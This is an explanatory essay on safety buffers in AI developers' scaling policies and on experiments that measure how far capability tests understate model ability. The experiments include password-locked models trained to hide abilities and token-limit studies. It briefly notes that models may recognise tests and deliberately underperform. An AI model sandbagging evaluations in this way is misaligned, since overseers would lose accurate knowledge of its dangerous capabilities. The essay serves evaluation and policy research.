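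Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that society faces the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one past its threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

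People worry most about the case between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The policy requires no delay in that case, though Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it. The new version could be more honest, since a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do may be worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure. But it is also much harder to check, because Anthropic has to judge the size of its own lead and the quality of its rivals' safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, perhaps through national laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

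Version 3.4 has no numerical buffer and no rule that ties testing to effective compute. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some it uses only internally. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model analysed before, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This rule addresses risks that policies beginning at release miss, since a model can do a lot of AI research inside a company before any customer sees it.

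The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the easily abused argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic has also raised the bar for what it calls a catastrophe. In 2023 the word meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. In 2026 the company uses it for harms such as threats to human existence. If a capability threshold stays the same while the harm it refers to becomes larger, the margin between the two grows on paper, although no model has become safer.

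Some early preparation now follows target dates. The Roadmap sets public goals with target dates, which Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on 6 October 2026. Work of this kind can give a developer lead time because it can start without waiting for a test result.

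### A threshold that includes a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a level of ability. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000 times (35²) in one year. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its wording could refer to either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, which differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the speed of progress.

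In version 3.4, a developer meets the threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. The rate must be double both what the developer would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

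Anthropic compares progress with both the earlier rate and the rate expected without AI because the two can give different answers. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the earlier rate of ninefold. Because 9 is 3², AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise. But progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. The company has been open about the difficulty. Still, a model that does half the work of AI research could fall below the threshold, and Anthropic made the change as it was getting closer to it.

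The word "expects", by contrast, allows Anthropic to declare the threshold reached before any existing model has the ability, so the early warning is now part of the capability threshold. Anthropic did this in November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company said it had met the threshold based on the models it expected to build, rather than those it had observed. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold" for automated R&D.

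A forecast of this kind is useful only if it triggers some preparation, and the policy is less clear about that. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and at least one outside organisation must then review any Risk Report that covers it if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. But this duty applies to models, and a company can expect to meet the threshold before it has a model that does. The commitment to delay is slightly broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

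Version 3.4 contains a hint of the older approach. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below this one, with less demanding safeguards, but the policy doesn't set any.

### Google DeepMind's movable alarm

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This sixfold figure was the interval between tests, whereas Anthropic's was the size of its buffer. Google said its early-warning evaluations would leave an adequate buffer but did not say how large. By the earlier formula, that buffer would have had to be wider than sixfold.

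Google introduced the alert threshold in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. The threshold ties the buffer to the time between tests. But Google publishes neither the width of the buffer nor the growth rate used to set it, so outsiders can confirm that the threshold exists but can't tell whether it would trigger early enough.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and narrowed the definitions of the critical levels to single out the most serious threats. A narrower definition makes a threshold easier to apply, but it can also make the threshold higher. The buffer widens if a company raises the capability threshold without moving the alarm, but if it raises both by the same amount, the buffer stays the same and everything below the new alarm receives less attention.

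The Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1, from April 2026, cover part of that range with safeguards against harm that is less than severe. Suppose Kestrel has a tracked level at 40, an alert threshold at 70 and a critical level at 90. If it scored 50, it would need safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm, even though it had not reached the alert threshold for the severe harm. With these levels, Google has partly answered the complaint that thresholds are too high to matter.

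Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. For example, Kestrel scores 72, which is above the alert threshold of 70. Google's experts then examine the model closely and find that it fails at every difficult step of making a weapon. It scored well because the test mostly measured textbook knowledge. They could raise the threshold to 80 or write a harder test.

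Allowing this makes sense because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful for detecting when the next model is closer to danger. But Anthropic needed its board's approval to make the same correction in 2023, while Google can make it as part of its ordinary response to an alert.

Repeated revisions could erode the buffer, even though each may look reasonable. If Google moves the alarm from 70 to 80, and later to 86, the buffer shrinks from 20 points to 4. The condition that the model must be "far" from the critical level prevents this only if someone has decided in advance how far is enough. A minimum distance, published beforehand and linked to the testing interval, would let Google correct a bad test without gradually using up its buffer.

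### OpenAI's move from forecasts to levels

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training, more often than either rival. At tenfold growth a year, a doubling takes 3.6 months, half as long as Anthropic's fourfold rise. OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, to give itself time to prepare safety and security measures, but it did not state a buffer. Some of its duties began when it forecast that a model would reach a given level. For instance, it had to strengthen security if a model had reached High or was forecast to do so.

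A forecast can do the same job as a buffer, possibly with fewer resources. If a developer can reliably forecast that its next model will reach High, it can start building safeguards immediately, whatever the current test scores are. If the forecast is unreliable, the developer has no backup unless it has also set its tests to trigger early.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the testing rule based on doublings and kept only the High and Critical levels. Automated tests now have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score leads to a closer look by experts or to a decision by OpenAI's internal safety advisory group. These scores serve as alerts, but Google's alert concerns a level that the model might reach before the next tests, rather than one it may already have reached. OpenAI can still get an early warning by setting the scores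 cautiously, or by treating a model as High when it cannot rule that level out, but it doesn't promise a buffer of a particular size.

This edition also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has really changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are more demanding than those in Anthropic's old footnote, though OpenAI again decides for itself whether it has met them.

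In 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which uses risk tiers. In August 2026 it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the terms of April 2025 are unlikely to be final.

### Meta's higher bar

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as any buffer below it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it described, if no safeguard could reduce that risk enough. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model that significantly helped with a scenario, but did not make it possible, was at the high level, and Meta would not release it.

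This puts the critical level very close to the harm itself, as in Framework A from the earlier table, with the high level below it as a kind of buffer. The word "uniquely" also makes the threshold depend on what else is available, unlike the fixed baselines that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, Meta could argue that its own new model does not uniquely enable anything. This approach better reflects what one more model adds. But if every company used it, each could point to the others' models, and the overall risk could keep rising without anyone crossing a threshold.

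### The margin in European law

Company frameworks came first and, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The most direct legal counterpart to the safety buffer is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and those who don't sign must show this by other means.

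A developer that signs the safety chapter has to define risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not yet reached, and to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainty in each of these areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment
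- the assessment itself, for example if testers did not draw out the model's full ability
- the safeguards, for example if users find a way round them

The first two correspond closely to the terms in the earlier formula, and the third is an addition. Most company buffers measure only how far a model is from a threshold, on the assumption that the safeguards will work once they are in place. A developer that follows the Code also has to allow for the safeguards failing. If filters stop 99% of dangerous requests in tests, for instance, the developer can't base its decision on that figure, because attackers will keep looking for gaps.

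Like most company frameworks, the Code gives no number. It requires an "appropriate" margin, and the developer proposes what that means. But a regulator can now disagree with the developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

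These powers apply to breaches of the Act, so the Commission could not fine a company merely for departing from the Code. It would have to argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce a serious risk. Without an agreed way to measure a buffer, that case could be hard to win. Still, a company cannot remove a duty under the Act with a board vote, as it can a number in its own policy.

The table lists the main promises in each document. "None stated" means the developer promised or implied a margin without giving its size.

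| Document | Date | Size of buffer | Testing interval | What an alert obliges | Who may change the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | 6x effective compute | Every 4x, and every 3 months | Pause unless security is ready; investigate | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | None stated | 4x, or 6 months of improvements | Full assessment; stronger safeguards if staff cannot rule the threshold out | Board, after consulting the Trust |
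| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | None stated | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Published risk analysis; delay only in two competitive situations | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | None stated | Every 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | A response plan | Google |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | None stated, but wide enough to last until the next tests | Regular, with no fixed figure | Closer assessment and a response plan, or a higher alert threshold | Google |
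| OpenAI, first edition | December 2023 | None stated | Every 2x during training | Safeguards matched to the level reached or forecast | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
| OpenAI, second edition | April 2025 | None stated | Before major releases | Closer assessment or a decision by the safety advisory group | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | "Appropriate" | Set by each developer | Further assessment and safeguards until the risk is acceptable | EU institutions, not the developer |

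## Experiments on how much testing misses

A safety buffer works only if it is wider than the elicitation gap. Suppose Kestrel has an alert threshold of 70 and a capability threshold of 90, which makes the buffer 20 points wide. If the developer's tests understate its ability by 25 points, Kestrel could have a true score of 94 but get only 69 on the tests, and the developer would receive no alert even though the model is already past the capability threshold. The developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed number to every score, because the gap varies with the model, the task and the tester's methods. Researchers have measured parts of the gap, mostly by testing a model with a simple method and then with a better one.

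### Gains in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the gap on the same scale as a buffer in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, rewording the request, or generating many answers and picking the best. Each technique had its own benchmarks, so they converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

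Researchers calculate the gain from a technique by adding it to a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and measuring the new score. They then estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the request. On two sets of maths problems, a Google PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better with this prompting than one with 540 billion did without it. Google had trained the PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The prompting therefore helped about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute (540/62). The gain was smaller on many other benchmarks.

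A ninefold gain exceeds Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. In the earlier example, where the level of concern was 600 units, a model that passed its test at 99 would perform like one at about 890 if somebody then discovered chain of thought. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20, so several could each have used up the whole buffer. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute.

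This comparison makes the buffer look worse than it was. If a tester already uses chain of thought, the test results include its gains, so the buffer only has to cover techniques that arrive after the test. Many techniques are narrow, like a calculator that helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have favoured benchmarks that made their own techniques look good. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which inflates the estimate for chain of thought, and data from newer models showed smaller gains. The gains from several techniques probably don't multiply when the techniques are combined.

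A fairer test is to add a technique to a model that already uses a good one. One group of researchers had a second model, called a verifier, choose the best of many solutions to a maths problem. They then improved the verifier by having people mark each step of the reasoning instead of checking only the final answer, and accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points. A model trained with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, but it is still larger than six.

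### How much more METR got out of GPT-4

METR (2024) ran experiments to help decide how large a safety margin should be. It gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and using a browser to answer hard questions. A scaffold, a program that lets a model use tools and work in steps, turned each version into an agent.

With the simplest scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried to raise the score with new prompts, more tools and a model trained on almost 9,000 human ratings. At every step, that model chose the best of eight actions. The score rose to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

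The results are reassuring about finished models, because once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, modest further effort may not improve its performance much. But Anthropic's first policy also promised tests during training, and the results are worrying there, because a model that has not yet had that training can look far weaker than it will a few weeks later.

METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It chose tasks partly because its agents sometimes succeeded on them, which can exaggerate the differences between agents. The estimate could be too low because METR did not have full access to the model and tried only some of the obvious techniques. OpenAI had also probably not optimised the model for dangerous tasks, so there may have been more easy improvements left on those than on ordinary ones. A tester can also accidentally lower a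 model's performance by choosing a poor agent program. Two public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

More recent work also suggests that a plain scaffold can be good enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the specialised coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Neither program seemed to outperform the default scaffolds on METR's tasks, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

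### Hiding an ability and looking for it

METR could not know how much ability its agents still weren't showing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to perform well when a request contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could therefore measure a model's actual ability by including the password. They then tried to recover that performance without the password through further training.

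Training on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also tended to recover hidden performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had a different password.

Poor demonstrations from a weaker model were much less useful, and the locked model often remained far below its real ability however many it had. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better at a task than the available experts or earlier models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

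If testers can't produce a good answer but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes in code. It worked less well in maths, because the locked model had learned to imitate a model so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to strengthen.

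Further training is a good way to find a hidden ability if the testers have strong examples, or if they can check answers and the model sometimes gets them right. Developers can usually meet one of these conditions in coding, but for the difficult steps of making a biological weapon, they may have neither expert examples they can safely use nor a quick way to check whether an answer would work.

These were small models with an artificial lock, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. In a toy version of the experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but they did eventually unlock. The method does not measure gains from tools or scaffolds. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make their scores even less reliable as a measure of ability.

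### Longer runs

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens, so a higher limit would have helped little. Recent models can benefit from many more tokens.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to study how token limits affect AI agents' success at hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens on each task. They could solve about 8% of the tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, and models from November 2025 gained more from higher limits than older ones did. The average run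 cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so an attacker doesn't need to be rich to exceed an ordinary test budget.

On two larger simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

The token limit also changes estimates of how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best recent models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when they had 50 million. One reason is that longer tasks use far more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions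 on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are likely to be the ones that most resemble a serious attack.

AISI knew that models could do more than they showed under its 2.5 million limit. It kept the limit because without it, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the task length, and because a common limit allows fair comparisons between models. The resulting score is a sensible way to track progress, but a developer can't use it to rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

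The effect is much smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
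| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result depends on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. When AISI instead raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%.

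On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the token limit more than 600-fold brought almost no gain. But McFadyen and colleagues got better results by dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts. On a pass-or-fail version of the benchmark, the chance that at least one attempt passed was 78%, compared with 50% for one long attempt. To benefit, a user has to recognize a good answer among the ten, and a novice often won't.

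Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could keep submitting answers improved on their first attempt by about 25 points when told whether each answer was right, and by about 9 points when not told. Both figures are on the high side because the study gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. Someone breaking into a computer learns almost at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas someone growing a virus may wait days or weeks. Long runs will therefore probably widen the elicitation gap more in cyber than in biology, though none of these studies tested making a weapon.

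Irregular suggests choosing a token limit by looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit increases, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because agents waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to what an economical attacker would do. But a state or a wealthy criminal group might pay much more for one success, so a developer that wants to rule out that its model has reached a threshold has to test with a higher limit.

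The gap also varies between models, because newer ones tend to gain more from long runs. A developer that measured the gap on last year's model and added the same correction to this year's score would probably still underestimate the new model.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

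ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them from one turn to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

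| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different settings, so the fair comparisons are within each row. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The higher-scoring adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for each standard run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used about half as many tokens. This effect differs from the one in AISI's studies, where higher scores required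 more computing.

The results of OpenAI's previous model, two months earlier, were a warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed the history. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out such settings so that comparisons between companies are fair.

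Both sides had a point, because they wanted to measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models. When OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, some news reports, including one by TNW, compared that figure with the older model's 7.8%. The fair comparison was between 7.8% and 62.7%. But the setup that produces a model's best performance is better for measuring what harm it could do, because an attacker could use that setup too.

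Astra's scores show that a carefully designed test can underestimate a model's score by more than a third of the scale because of how it handles the model's memory. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability, with a threshold at 90%, Astra would have scored well below the threshold at every setting with the standard harness.

These game results do not show that real tests for dangerous abilities miss this much. The games are long and depend heavily on remembering earlier events, so losing the reasoning between turns hurts performance unusually badly. It would matter much less in a set of separate questions about virology. Outside testers using a common harness are also more likely to make this mistake than a developer, which knows its own model's features and can turn them on. METR's comparison of coding programs found no such advantage for developers' own software, though it used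 different models and tasks.

We also can't say whether the difference is larger or smaller than a sixfold buffer, because ARC Prize didn't measure how much extra training compute would raise Astra's score in the standard harness from 62.7% to 99.9%. And since 99.9% is almost the top of the scale, we can't tell from this score how much further a still better harness would raise the model's performance.

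### Techniques nobody has found yet

Each of these experiments compares one known method with another. Even Greenblatt and colleagues knew the full size of their gap only because they had created it. No experiment can include methods invented after the test.

The obvious alternative is to forecast from past gains. Eli and Joel made an early attempt in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Such forecasts are difficult partly because it is unclear whether the total improvement from combining techniques has a ceiling, a question Davidson and colleagues could not answer. Some techniques also do little until models are good enough to use them, as happened with long runs. AISI explains that extra tokens rarely changed the results of cyber tests until about November 2025, because many models lost track of what they were doing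 or could not recover from mistakes. A careful tester early that year could have tried a much higher token limit, seen little improvement and reasonably gone back to the cheaper test, which would then have underestimated the models released that winter.

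## Trend studies: can the distance to a threshold be measured?

A buffer of "six times" means nothing until the developer specifies the unit. In its first policy, Anthropic used effective compute, which a developer can estimate from how well a model predicts text. Testing organisations measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, and some newer promises are set in days. All of these are easier to measure than danger, but a buffer needs a unit that also tracks how far a model is from a capability threshold.

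### Predicting the next token

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. The average loss on text outside its training data is its cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

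In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested using this loss to track effective compute. In principle, a developer trains several models with its old method, plots their loss against compute, and finds where the new model would sit on that curve. If the new model used 100 units but has a loss that the old method would reach only at 300, its effective compute is 300. The curve usually has roughly this form:

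loss = floor + *A* × *C*⁻ᵃ

*C* is compute, and *A* and *a* are constants that the developer fits to its own models. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text completely.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its own figures in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The percentages below are the typical (geometric mean) probabilities that the model gave to the correct token, calculated from each figure assuming natural logarithms.

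| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these recent models | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
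| Future models | about 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Small changes in the numbers come with very large changes in ability. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Pachocki expects it to bring abilities that OpenAI may not be testing for today.

Nobody knows the floor, so it is hard to say how far away 0.70 is in effective compute. Suppose the exponent *a* is 0.05. With a floor of zero, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes (0.76/0.70)²⁰, or about 5 times the effective compute. With a floor of 0.5, it takes (0.26/0.20)²⁰, or about 190 times. A developer would fit the floor and the exponent together, which would narrow the range considerably, but outsiders have neither number. Pachocki accepts that the floor is unknown and adds that as models approach it, progress in perplexity will appear to slow even though smaller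 gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

### A limit without a named danger

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written chain of thought. He expects models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range to recognise tests more often, and the main ways of auditing their behaviour to work less well.

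Unlike an ordinary capability threshold, this limit would apply even if nobody could name a particular harm. That is an advantage if no test covers the next dangerous ability. But without a specified harm, the threshold-to-harm margin is completely unknown, and the limit could be far too early or too late. It would also need its own buffer, because if new abilities may appear at 0.70, a limit at exactly 0.70 leaves no room for error.

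OpenAI followed the essay on 30 November with a broader statement calling for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI described perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. The test for the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI gave no number for that threshold, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

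Loss is attractive as an alarm mainly because a developer can easily measure it throughout a training run, without building an agent or hiring biologists. This would almost eliminate the testing interval as a factor in the buffer condition, where it is multiplied by growth during the response and later improvement. But of these three factors, loss deals worst with later improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but argues that they miss at least half the picture because they measure only pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. METR estimates that the longest task a model could complete half the time rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214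 minutes for GPT-5, about sixtyfold. A developer that tracked only its models' loss would have seen little of this improvement.

Pachocki concedes this too, saying that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. A limit on loss alone would also give developers a reason to put more effort into training that the limit doesn't cover.

PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. The laboratories use different training and test data and divide text into tokens differently. For example, suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same file. If one model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits the file into 250 tokens, the model's average loss per token is 0.80. If the other model's tokenizer splits it into 225 larger tokens, the average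 is 0.89. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two models predict the file equally well.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could make part of the flat stretch misleading. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a wider worry that the shape of the whole graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

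For a safety buffer, each developer could compare its new model with its own earlier ones, using the same data and tokenizer, without needing comparisons between companies. Mowshowitz thinks this would be the most useful information at first. A common limit is harder to set, because a company that stops at 0.70 wants to know that its rival's 0.70 means the same thing. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless considers perplexity a natural measure for such limits, and one of her colleagues prefers it to raw compute, which doesn't reflect gains in efficiency.

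### Sudden or gradual?

Even a developer who could measure loss perfectly would not know when a particular ability will appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. GPT-3 models, for example, could barely do simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, when they improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, developers are much more likely to overshoot a threshold.

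Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

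A task with many steps shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose an attack has 20 equally hard steps, and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

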